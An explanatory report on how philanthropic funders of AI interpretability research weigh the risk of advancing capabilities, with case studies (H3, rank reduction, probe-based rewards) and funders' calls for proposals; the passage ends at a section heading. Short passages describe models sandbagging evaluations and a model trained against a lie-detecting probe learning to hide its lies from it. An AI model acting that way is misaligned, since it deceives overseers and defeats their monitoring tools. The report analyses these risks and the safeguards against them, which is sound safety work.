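# How philanthropic funders of interpretability research handle the risk of advancing AI capabilities

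## Interpretability, capability spillover and how a grant is decided

Interpretability research examines an AI model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers computed for a particular input) to explain, predict or change the model's behaviour. Several philanthropic funders pay for this research because they expect it to make advanced AI safer. The same findings might also help developers build the more capable models that many of these funders worry about.

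Suppose a university group asks a foundation for $400,000 to study how a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, stores facts. If the project succeeds, engineers could detect false answers by comparing what a model tells users with the facts it has stored. But the findings might also show developers how to store more facts in the same number of weights, or how to train a model on less data. Once the group publishes its paper, every AI company can use it, so the grant could make models more capable as well as safer. Whether the grant was a good one depends on how much it advances each. A funder worried about AI would accept a day's progress on training in return for a month's progress on lie detection, but not the reverse. The foundation has to decide before anyone knows how much of each the project will produce.

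### Looking inside a model

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms a model learns from it. Black-box techniques leave those mechanisms unexplained because they use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box techniques also use its internals. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, says in *AI Interpretability* that a funder would want white-box techniques because the reasoning behind an answer is hard to check from the answer alone, and examining a model's internals might reveal that it knowingly gives harmful advice.

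A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as falsehood. They give the model many statements they already know to be true or false, and record its activations at some layer for each statement as a list of numbers, h. Then they fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for false statements and negative for true ones. The probe classifies a new statement by the sign of that sum. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the foundation's 2026 call for proposals, ranked supervised probing as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour. But because a probe picks up correlations, one trained on carelessly chosen statements may have learned to detect negated sentences instead of false ones.

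Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations or weights. If researchers have found a direction v in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, they can add a multiple of it to the activation h as the model writes, giving h + αv, and see whether the answers become more truthful. Schmidt Sciences conceded in the same call that nobody can yet reliably steer a model into complete truthfulness.

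Reverse engineering is more ambitious. Researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small model that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The model had learned a Fourier method, which turns each number into waves and in effect adds angles around a circle, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Large models are much harder to take apart because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which leaves no obvious set of parts to study.

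When funders wrote their recent calls for proposals, it was still uncertain how useful interpretability was in practice. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, noted in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that interpretability methods had beaten black-box methods in only a few instances. A technique that works less well than simple prompting is a weak safety tool, but it is also unlikely to improve a product. As the tools get better, funders have to think more about their uses for both safety and capabilities.

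### Three routes to a more capable model

Capability spillover occurs when safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more capable. Funders often call it a "capabilities externality". It can happen in three ways, and a precaution against one may have no effect on the others.

Most directly, a finding can improve training or architecture, as in the example of the stored facts. Part of the field sees this as an aim as well as a risk. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences. The review lists better training and better inference (running a finished model) among the field's goals, alongside monitoring for dangerous behaviour. So a researcher may be hoping for a result that a funder would count as spillover.

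A safety grant outside interpretability also combines safety work with work that could advance capabilities. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an award to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are trying to develop an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, whose results people can predict and so steer towards safer outcomes. They will also test whether a change to the network's attention blocks speeds up training and improves performance. A funder probably could not support the safety work in this project without also supporting the capabilities work.

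Spillover can also come from a tool that raises the performance of a finished model. Open Philanthropy invited work on steering and on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Evaluators need elicitation because a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, by accident or on purpose, may pass as harmless. A company selling the model would also want the technique, because it could improve the product. Elicitation draws on abilities the model already has, so the gain is probably smaller than a better training method would bring, but it doesn't require training a new model.

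Grants can also advance capabilities through the people they train. A doctoral student may use a grant to learn how large models work inside, then join an AI company to make its models better. Safety funders and industry draw on the same pool of researchers. Open Philanthropy told researchers that they could apply for money to start a university laboratory even if they thought they might go into industry instead, and several contributors to the review for Schmidt Sciences worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A job at such a company may not involve capabilities work, though, and some people move in the other direction. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) announced a programme to find founders for new safety projects, aimed particularly at staff of the leading AI companies.

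A careful reader of a proposal has a fair chance of noticing a tool that would raise performance, and the grantee can measure the effect by running standard benchmarks with and without the tool. Findings that improve training are harder to foresee, because the person who uses one to build a better architecture may be someone the applicant has never met. The proposal is almost no help in predicting spillover through the student, which depends on a job offer three years later.

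### Where a screen could sit

A screen is any step in grantmaking where a funder can reject, change or restrict a proposal because of its expected capability spillover. A funder can screen at five points, which an application reaches roughly in order.

The process often starts with a request for proposals (RFP), a published call that describes the work a funder wants, who may apply and how the funder will judge proposals. For its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. A funder can include a scope exclusion in the call, stating that it will not fund a certain kind of work, such as research whose main product would be a stronger model. An exclusion is easy to write and anyone can read it, but applicants can word their proposals to get around it, and it applies only to those who answer a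 call. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders.

Applicants next submit a short application. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words, expected to reply within two weeks, and then invited promising applicants to send research plans, a timeline and a budget. A funder could ask at either stage whether the work might make models more capable and what the applicant would do about it, but the full proposal is the better place because 300 words leave little room for an answer. Funders already ask about a project's benefits. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their project to the dangers described in the call. This amounts to asking for a theory of impact, the steps by which a funder or applicant expects a project to reduce risk.

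Expert review follows, when fewer applications remain. The Alignment Project, the programme behind the Stanford award, received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. UK AISI staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their theory of change (another name for a theory of impact), plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won awards. Staff could have checked for capability spillover after shortlisting, while they were still helping applicants revise their plans. This would have required about 100 careful readings instead of 800 and missed no funded project.

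Reviewers commonly use fixed criteria. Schmidt Sciences set six for its interpretability call: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and cost effectiveness. A funder could add capability spillover as a scoring criterion. Every reviewer would then have to consider it and record a score, but reviewers would first need to roughly agree on what deserves a bad one.

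Where a funder has no criterion for capability spillover, reviewers decide whether and how to consider it. A reviewer may mark a proposal down for it under "potential impact", raise it with the applicant on a call, or never think of it. Reviewers can adapt their judgement to any case, but the decision rests with very few people. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who led the investigation. The funder recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

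Finally, a funder can attach a condition on publication to the award. The grantee might agree to delay a risky result, share it with only a few people or show it to the funder first. Unlike anything earlier in the process, a condition lets the funder respond to what the research finds, provided the funder hears about it in time. Schmidt Sciences requires interim and final reports and meets with grantees, but it describes those meetings as "not evaluative".

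### The funders and what they publish

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the change to its growing number of donors, though most of its money still comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

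The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the post announcing its successor. The fund is now closing. Its managers say in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the successor.

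Schmidt Sciences put $10 million into 27 projects in the first round of its AI safety programme (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). In 2026 it offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability, and up to $5 million or more under a broader call on trustworthy AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.33 million in 2025, some of it for biosecurity and other causes (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The fund's estimates for 2026 range from $20 million to $40 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and that Manifund, an open platform where individual "regrantors" make their own decisions, moved about $6 million.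 The Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and foundations, including Schmidt Sciences, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

None of these totals is for interpretability alone, and they overlap where one funder gives through another. They also vary by source. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the funder reports $351 million, because the Bulletin's compiler added up all the public grants from two funds.

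Outsiders can read calls for proposals, selection criteria, lists of public grants and anything else grantmakers post, but they can seldom read rejected applications, reviewers' scores or notes from grant investigations. The absence of spillover from a call therefore doesn't show that the grantmakers ignored it. They may have rejected a proposal because of it and told only the applicant.

Funders differ in how much they disclose about their grants. Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its grants, and the bulletin's compiler could not establish the total for the unpublished ones. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions an annual report on Longview's pooled fund, which anyone can join, but most of Longview's money moves through recommendations to individual donors. The Long-Term Future Fund had not posted a payout report for a long time before it began to close. Its successor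 plans quarterly reports that explain a sample of its grants, and will leave some grants out of its public database where the work needs privacy.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, each drew curves for how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn set how far to defer to each recommender, an algorithm combined the curves, and Tallinn could adjust the result. The fund then published the amounts. A recommender who thought a project would speed up AI capabilities could have drawn a lower curve for it, but an outsider would see only a smaller grant.

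## Whether interpretability has made models more capable: four cases

The more often interpretability work has made models more capable, the more a funder should mark it down for that risk. Few examples have been published, and in most of them it is hard to separate interpretability's contribution from everything else the engineers knew. The best-known example began with a safety-motivated study at the AI company Anthropic, which led to a new architecture at Stanford nine months later.

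### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

Most language models are transformers. They read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use a mechanism called attention to process each token using information from earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how transformers pick up patterns from the text they are given, an ability called in-context learning. The paper measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

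They traced much of this ability to pairs of attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. Suppose a passage has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again. An early head has already copied into each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the information that "Ada" preceded it. A later head, the induction head, uses these records to locate "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next word. This works even for pairs that never appeared in training.

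In small models, the researchers could switch off individual heads and measure the effect. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads form during the same short stretch of training when most in-context learning appears, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in. The researchers were motivated by safety, because a model that learns from its context is harder to predict. They hoped that reverse engineering would help people anticipate problems in more powerful systems.

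Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted an alternative to attention that needs less compute. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model carries a fixed-size summary from token to token. It updates the summary x by the rule xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ, where uᵢ is the new input and A and B are matrices. The compute it needs grows almost in proportion to the text's length. But state space models predicted text less well than transformers.

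To find out why, the Stanford group gave small two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the "induction head" task, a special marker appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that such skills account for most in-context learning. Transformers solved both tasks, while two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did not.

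The group then designed a layer, H3, to pass them. Its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and each SSM is a state space model. In the example above, one part of the layer handles the key "a". The shift SSM holds on to the previous token, so when "2" arrives the layer has a signal that "a" came just before. Multiplying by V lets the "2" through to the diagonal SSM, which stores it. When "4" arrives, the previous token was "c", the signal is zero and nothing gets through. At the final "a", multiplying by Q releases the stored "2".

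The researchers also trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and scored them by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The hybrids keep two attention layers and replace the rest.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
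| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | – | – | 19.6 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

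Magdalena Wache's LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Wache noted that the Stanford group credited the induction heads paper, and that Hyena's developers, who built on H3, said their architecture would not have been possible without research on how transformers work inside. Wache doubted that either architecture would become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of the example. Wache called capability spillover a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but acknowledged that secrecy would have major downsides and left the question open.

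One sentence Wache quotes from Fu and colleagues is weak evidence, because it explains how attention, not H3, could solve associative recall. Their main text supports Wache better, since it presents H3 as a layer designed for the tasks that Olsson and colleagues had tied to in-context learning. Interpretability seems to have given the designers a target. They took the layer's form from linear attention, an earlier substitute for attention that needs less compute, and the recall task from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Part of H3's speed came from a new algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips, which did not draw on the work on induction heads.

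The perplexities in the table suggest that hybrids would have done almost as well without H3. Gated State Spaces failed the induction head task almost completely, and it trailed H3 by 3 points of perplexity when neither model had attention. With two attention layers, it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Designing for recall apparently helped a lot in models without attention, but very little once a couple of attention layers could handle recall. This is only one comparison, at one small model size.

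A year later, the same laboratory tested H3 against a stronger transformer in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023). H3 did worse, with a perplexity of 12.06 against the transformer's 11.01, even though it had more parameters. The researchers sorted the errors by type of token and found that 82% of the average gap between attention and its rivals came from tokens completing a pair already seen in the passage, which made up only 6.4% of the text. The earlier artificial tasks had missed this problem because they required a single recall from a tiny vocabulary, whereas ordinary text requires many. The problem appeared in a harder test with several recalls per sequence. The researchers then added attention at just the repeated pairs, and these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap.

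Hybrids have since become common. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 families of models. They found that designs mixing different kinds of layer are increasingly used, and that high-performing models still rely on some direct retrieval of earlier tokens. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) tests hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters and only a few full attention layers, a pattern similar to H3's. Their other layers are newer than H3, so Wache was probably right about the H3 layer but too quick to dismiss the type of architecture.

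The recall tests have lasted too. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) used them to guide the design of new hybrids, and *Retrievit* (2026) recommends such tasks because they let designers try out ideas much faster than full training runs. Interpretability probably deserves only part of the credit. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) names Olsson and colleagues as the source of the associative recall task, but Arora and colleagues trace the underlying idea back to 1969. The induction heads study probably gave designers a new reason to use an old test and slightly hastened a move to hybrids that Gated State Spaces had already begun.

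### Removing noise from weights

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, made finished models more accurate by deleting part of their weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a product of two vectors, u and v, scaled by a number σ, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The researchers kept the first k pieces of a matrix and discarded the rest, a step called rank reduction, which required no further training of the model. They tried this on different matrices, in different layers and with different values of k. For each task, they chose the best setting using a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest.

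GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 13.1% of questions correctly on CounterFact, a test of facts from Wikipedia. It answered 24.0% correctly after a reduction in a single layer and 29.2% after reductions in several layers. Other results were uneven. Llama 2, a model from Meta, rose from 44.8% to 63.4% on a reasoning test but only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact. GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts. Reductions in one type of matrix also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0.

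Most of the recovered answers concerned facts that were rare in the training data. When the researchers ran GPT-J with only the smaller pieces of a matrix, the ones they had discarded, it produced common words such as "the", or wrong answers of the right kind. They suggest that the full matrix combines conflicting answers, which results in a generic word, and that removing the smaller pieces allows the model to give the right answer.

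This project is a weak example of safety research advancing capabilities. The researchers worked at MIT and Microsoft Research, introduced their method as a way to improve performance, and found the gain by searching through settings. They explained it afterwards by analyzing the weights. They did take the CounterFact test from interpretability research on locating and editing facts inside models.

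The improvement would probably have come anyway. Engineers had long used the same decomposition to shrink models, but they usually cut every layer by the same amount and saw accuracy stay level or fall. Someone would soon have tried cutting one layer at a time. The method also needs labelled examples for each task, and its language results come from three models that are far out of date, so those results are a poor guide to what a current model would gain.

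### Probes as training rewards

A more recent project used interpretability during training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs, which is easy in mathematics or programming because a computer can check the answer. Checking every claim in a long biography is much harder. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to check such claims. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model invents.

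The researchers had Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then labelled the claims as supported or false. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward combines their scores with Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

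The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing an answer, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Hallucinations fell by about 31% when the researchers gave the untrained model the same probes and inserted its corrections, so a large part of the benefit did not depend on reinforcement learning. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42% of those.

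Gemma did not become more capable in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less. It also made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply learned to say less. Still, companies want products that make fewer false claims, and the method could have uses well beyond reducing hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues hope to use it for the safety aim of making models less inclined to agree with users, but also to shorten models' code and reasoning without hurting performance, which any developer would want.

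Without probes, a developer could have used Gemini's judgements directly as the reward. The researchers estimate that this would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,818. A large AI company could pay the higher price if it cared enough about the result, so the interpretability work mainly saves it money. A university laboratory might not be able to run the experiment without that work.

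There is a safety objection to the whole approach. A model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector can learn to stop lying, but it can also learn to represent its lies in a way the detector misses, and its developers would then lose a tool they might later need for monitoring. This harm is separate from capability spillover, and a funder who asks only whether the model will get stronger could overlook it.

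Goodfire addressed this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy reads the text that the model in training has written, and the probes score the copy's activations. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post accompanying the paper, explains that the model in training can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by disguising its own activations. After training, the researchers also ran the probes on the new model's activations, and the probes identified good corrections about as reliably as before.

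This result is encouraging, but it comes from 360 training steps on one fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change it. Using a frozen copy also can't stop the model from producing false sentences that happen to score well. The researchers looked for such failures by hand, but their headline figures relied on Gemini, which had also labelled the data for the probes. Any errors Gemini tends to miss could therefore have affected both the probes and the figures.

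### When looking inside does not help

Open Philanthropy suggested in its 2025 call that white-box techniques usually work less well than simpler ones. If so, cases like these should be rare. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can rewrite its instructions or fine-tune it (train it further on examples). If steering works less well than either, companies and safety teams have little reason to use it.

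Commenters under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about this. One wrote that attempts to reverse engineer networks had achieved nothing impressive and that other techniques often served safety better. Another agreed about the record but replied that interpretability should then be expected to do little for capabilities either. A third believed that researchers had used interpretability more often and more successfully for capabilities than for alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend). This commenter expected the pattern to continue because capabilities work is easier and employs more people.

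The most useful reply was that "easier" may mean that there are many ways to make a model more capable. One more way would then add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable. Nobody in the discussion offered data to settle this. The question matters a lot to funders, because a finding that helps capabilities and alignment equally in a technical sense could still be worth funding.

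Goodfire's results count against the claim that white-box methods add nothing. When the researchers generated 256 candidate corrections for each hallucination, the probes chose successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when grading its own work. Gemma's activations contained information that its written grades did not reflect. However, Gemma was a weak judge. The researchers used Gemini with web search as the standard of truth, and the probes' advantage over Gemini was their lower price. A company may adopt a white-box method that is no more accurate than the alternative if it is much cheaper, so accuracy alone is an incomplete guide to spillover.

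In the H3 case, tasks inspired by the study of induction heads failed to reveal the weakness of the new architectures. Arora and colleagues later found it with a black-box method, sorting the models' prediction errors on ordinary text. Designers can often learn where an architecture falls short by studying the model's outputs.

But the comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning test only techniques such as steering and probing. Even if those techniques lost every time, findings about a model's mechanisms could still help someone design the next one. Fu and colleagues, for example, used an idea about what transformers do well, not an interpretability technique. Poor results for white-box tools are therefore more reassuring about the risk that the tools will advance capabilities than about the risk that discoveries will.

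### What a reviewer could have foreseen

A reviewer of a proposal for the induction heads study could have noticed that it set out to explain one of the most valuable abilities of transformers, and that anyone building a rival to transformers would want the explanation. The reviewer could not have predicted H3, which came from people at another institution. The general warning that a study "may help architects" would apply to most good reverse engineering, and a funder that rejected proposals on that basis would reject much of the field. A safety funder would also have had no later chance to refuse funding to the Stanford group that developed H3. The acknowledgements in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* list government agencies and technology companies, but no funder devoted to AI safety.

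The gains from rank reduction surprised the researchers who found them. A proposal to study what different parts of a weight matrix store would have looked like basic science, perhaps with a use in making models smaller, and no reviewer would have predicted the gains. But ordinary accuracy tests showed them clearly, so a funder that had asked grantees to report unexpected improvements could have learned of them before publication.

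Goodfire's project would have been the easiest to judge, because a proposal would almost certainly have said that the probes would be used to train the model. A reviewer could have foreseen that the product might improve and that the model might learn to evade the probes. The reviewer could then have asked for two precautions that Goodfire did take, scoring with a frozen copy of the model and running benchmarks before and after training, and one that it did not, a final evaluation by a judge that had not labelled the training data.

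A reviewer can ask how a new steering or monitoring technique compares with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task, and what it costs. If it has performed much worse so far, it is unlikely to advance capabilities soon, and the applicant needs to explain why the work would still help safety. That is easier to explain for a lie detector than for steering, since better instructions are of little use if the model may be lying about whether it follows them.

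Reviewers also now have H3 as a precedent. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models the linear attention layers help determine what to look for, and the full attention layers retrieve it. Designers of hybrids have to decide how many layers of each kind to use and where to put them. A reviewer assessing that project as a proposal could have predicted that these designers would read the results, but not whether they would find anything useful.

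## Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals in 2021 and 2025

Open Philanthropy described the interpretability research it wanted in two calls for proposals, one in 2021 and a larger one in 2025. Neither contains a rule about capability spillover. Open Philanthropy did expect applicants to explain how their work would make AI safer, which may have kept out some projects that such a rule would catch. But in several places it asked for models that perform well, or counted better performance as a success.

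### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project, over at most two years, for alignment research on large neural networks. In *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, worried mainly that AI systems more capable than people might acquire goals nobody intended and take power to pursue them. They thought such systems might also be cheaper or quicker to build than safe ones, which would tempt companies and armies to deploy them. They therefore wanted research that makes it easier to build powerful systems whose goals people can be confident in.

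By this argument, research that helps safe models become as good and as cheap as unsafe ones is safety research. If a safe model costs twice as much to train as an equally able unsafe one, a company in a race will probably choose the unsafe one. A funder who accepts this can't treat every performance gain as harmful, and has to ask whether the gain would help only the safe design or every model.

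The 2021 call had four research directions: interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, truthful and honest AI, and better human feedback. For truthful and honest AI, Open Philanthropy wanted systems that avoid falsehoods while doing well on standard benchmarks. For human feedback, it was especially interested in using better feedback to train models for tasks they would otherwise struggle to complete. That work is hard to tell apart from capabilities work, since any AI company also wants models that can complete such tasks.

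Applicants had to send a project description of two to five pages covering the planned steps, the hoped-for outcome and an "explanation of impact". In the last part, they had to explain how the outcome would help prevent the failures described in the call or otherwise make a takeover by power-seeking AI less likely. Open Philanthropy told applicants to spend most of their space on the first two parts, but warned that staff would examine the third critically. Open Philanthropy did not ask who else might use the results, or for what.

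Staff could still have raised spillover in private. They reviewed proposals in two stages and could question or interview applicants who passed the first. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months, so staff would hear about unexpected results while the research was under way. Open Philanthropy has not published what it asked in the interviews or learned from the reports.

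### Olah's interpretability brief

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote the brief for that part of the call, *Interpretability* (2021). He was mainly concerned with safety problems that nobody thinks to test for. Software engineers catch many such problems by reading code. Olah compared a network's parameters to a program's low-level instructions and hoped researchers could translate them into algorithms a person can read and check.

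Olah set six requirements. Projects should map parameters to understandable algorithms and favor a rigorous account of one small part of a model over a loose account of the whole. Their methods should be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, work on standard networks, offer a plausible path to a complete explanation, and remain feasible as models grow.

All six requirements concern the quality of the understanding, and two of them probably increase spillover into capabilities. Findings about standard networks are useful to everyone who builds them, and companies can apply scalable methods to their largest models. But dropping these two requirements would have made the research much less useful for safety, because auditors also need methods that work on the models people use.

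The brief also listed five questions of particular interest. Three were about what makes a model produce true or false statements, how it represents other people's beliefs and emotions, and whether it deliberately deceives users. The other two were more closely related to capabilities. Olah wanted to know how language models store facts, so that people could use a model's knowledge without trusting its answers. Olah also wanted to know how models learn from their context, in case this involves a learned process with goals of its own.

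Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic addressed that last subject in their study of induction heads, published the following year, and the Stanford group drew on the study to design H3. The study did not depend on this call, but a reviewer applying Olah's brief would have rated a similar proposal higher because of its subject. The best-known case of interpretability research contributing to capabilities therefore came from a question that the funder considered especially important for safety.

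Olah's long-term aim was for researchers to understand a modern neural network completely. The closest anyone had come was with InceptionV1, an image classifier, where researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons. Olah would also accept a network designed to be interpretable, provided it was "equally performant and easy to train". Without this condition, someone could have met the goal with a model too simple to be interesting. The condition also fits Beckstead and Bergal's argument that a safe design has to compete with unsafe ones.

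But the condition sets only a minimum, so a design that was easy to understand and much better than the transformer would also have met it. AI companies would have adopted such a design quickly. That might be excellent for safety, because people could then inspect the most capable models. It might also bring dangerous models closer before anyone had learned to inspect them well. Olah did not discuss how to weigh these possibilities.

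Olah also suggested studying why models sometimes suddenly become much better at a task, such as arithmetic, as they get larger. A sudden change could bring a safety problem that smaller models did not have, so Olah wanted to know what happens inside the network and whether researchers could detect such changes automatically. The answers would also be useful to a company planning an expensive training run.

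Bergal and Beckstead posted the brief on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response from November 2021, strongly supports the research but considers one way it could go wrong. If developers train a model not to show certain thoughts, the model may learn to hide them. Goodfire later used a frozen copy of its model to guard against this.

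The same writer wanted researchers to test their understanding by replacing parts of a network with handwritten code. In an earlier experiment, removing a set of neurons that detect curves had reduced an image model's accuracy by 3.3%, and a handwritten substitute had recovered half of the loss. The writer hoped for substitutes that worked at least as well as the originals, which would be much better evidence that researchers had understood the originals. Neither the writer nor anyone who replied to the post discussed whether a substitute that worked better might be a problem. This is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought, and H3 did not exist yet, but applicants who followed the discussion would have had little reason to raise spillover themselves.

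### The interpretability areas in 2025

Open Philanthropy sorted the 21 research areas in its 2025 call into five groups. It marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar, and it encouraged undecided applicants to avoid those three. Staff acknowledged that the selection leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew. Seven areas were about making models more transparent, and *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the call, gives the conditions for each.

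| Area | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Compare with the strongest black-box methods |
| Activation monitoring | Standard | Compare with strong alternatives; focus on catching bad actions |
| Finding feature representations | Standard | Name the weakness of current methods that the project will address |
| Toy models | Standard | Explain an important phenomenon, or choose a small network likely to teach something new |
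| Externalizing reasoning | Standard | Use readable reasoning; go beyond what companies already have reason to do; give a budget |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Standard | None listed |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model; test whether it is easier to interpret; give a budget |

Open Philanthropy's priorities had changed since Olah's brief. Olah preferred a rigorous explanation of a small part of a network, but the only one of these seven areas that Open Philanthropy favoured was putting partial understanding to practical use. This probably made spillover easier to foresee, since a reviewer can ask what a company would do with a better steering method. Open Philanthropy didn't include that question in its published criteria.

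Open Philanthropy suggested capability elicitation as one use of this research. It wrote that strong versions could serve as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation", and gave Sharma and colleagues' method of removing noise from weights as an example. Staff had therefore noticed that the research could make models more capable, and they presented this as a benefit.

This choice has two reasonable defences. AI companies already spend heavily on getting more from finished models, so a university project may add little. Underestimating a dangerous model could also do more harm than modestly improving a safe one. Both defences depend on how much a project improves a model, which a grantee could measure. In the guide, Open Philanthropy neither made these arguments nor asked applicants to estimate the improvement.

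Open Philanthropy asked for comparisons with black-box methods. It cited an attempt to reduce bias in which steering worked no better than changing the prompt, and wanted to know where white-box methods could do better. Possible cases included models that conceal information even when users ask for it directly, and tasks that need long, detailed instructions. A successful project would give companies a better way to control their products as well as a better safety tool. But Open Philanthropy could also have used the comparisons to judge, before publication, how much the work might advance capabilities, without asking grantees for more experiments.

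In the research area on toy models, small networks that researchers study in place of large ones, Open Philanthropy again invited research on how models learn from context. It cited Olsson and colleagues as an example of what such research can achieve, and hoped that further work might improve the understanding of learning in general. H3 had been public for more than two years by then, but the guide contains no warning about results that could help people design new architectures.

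### The closest things to a spillover rule
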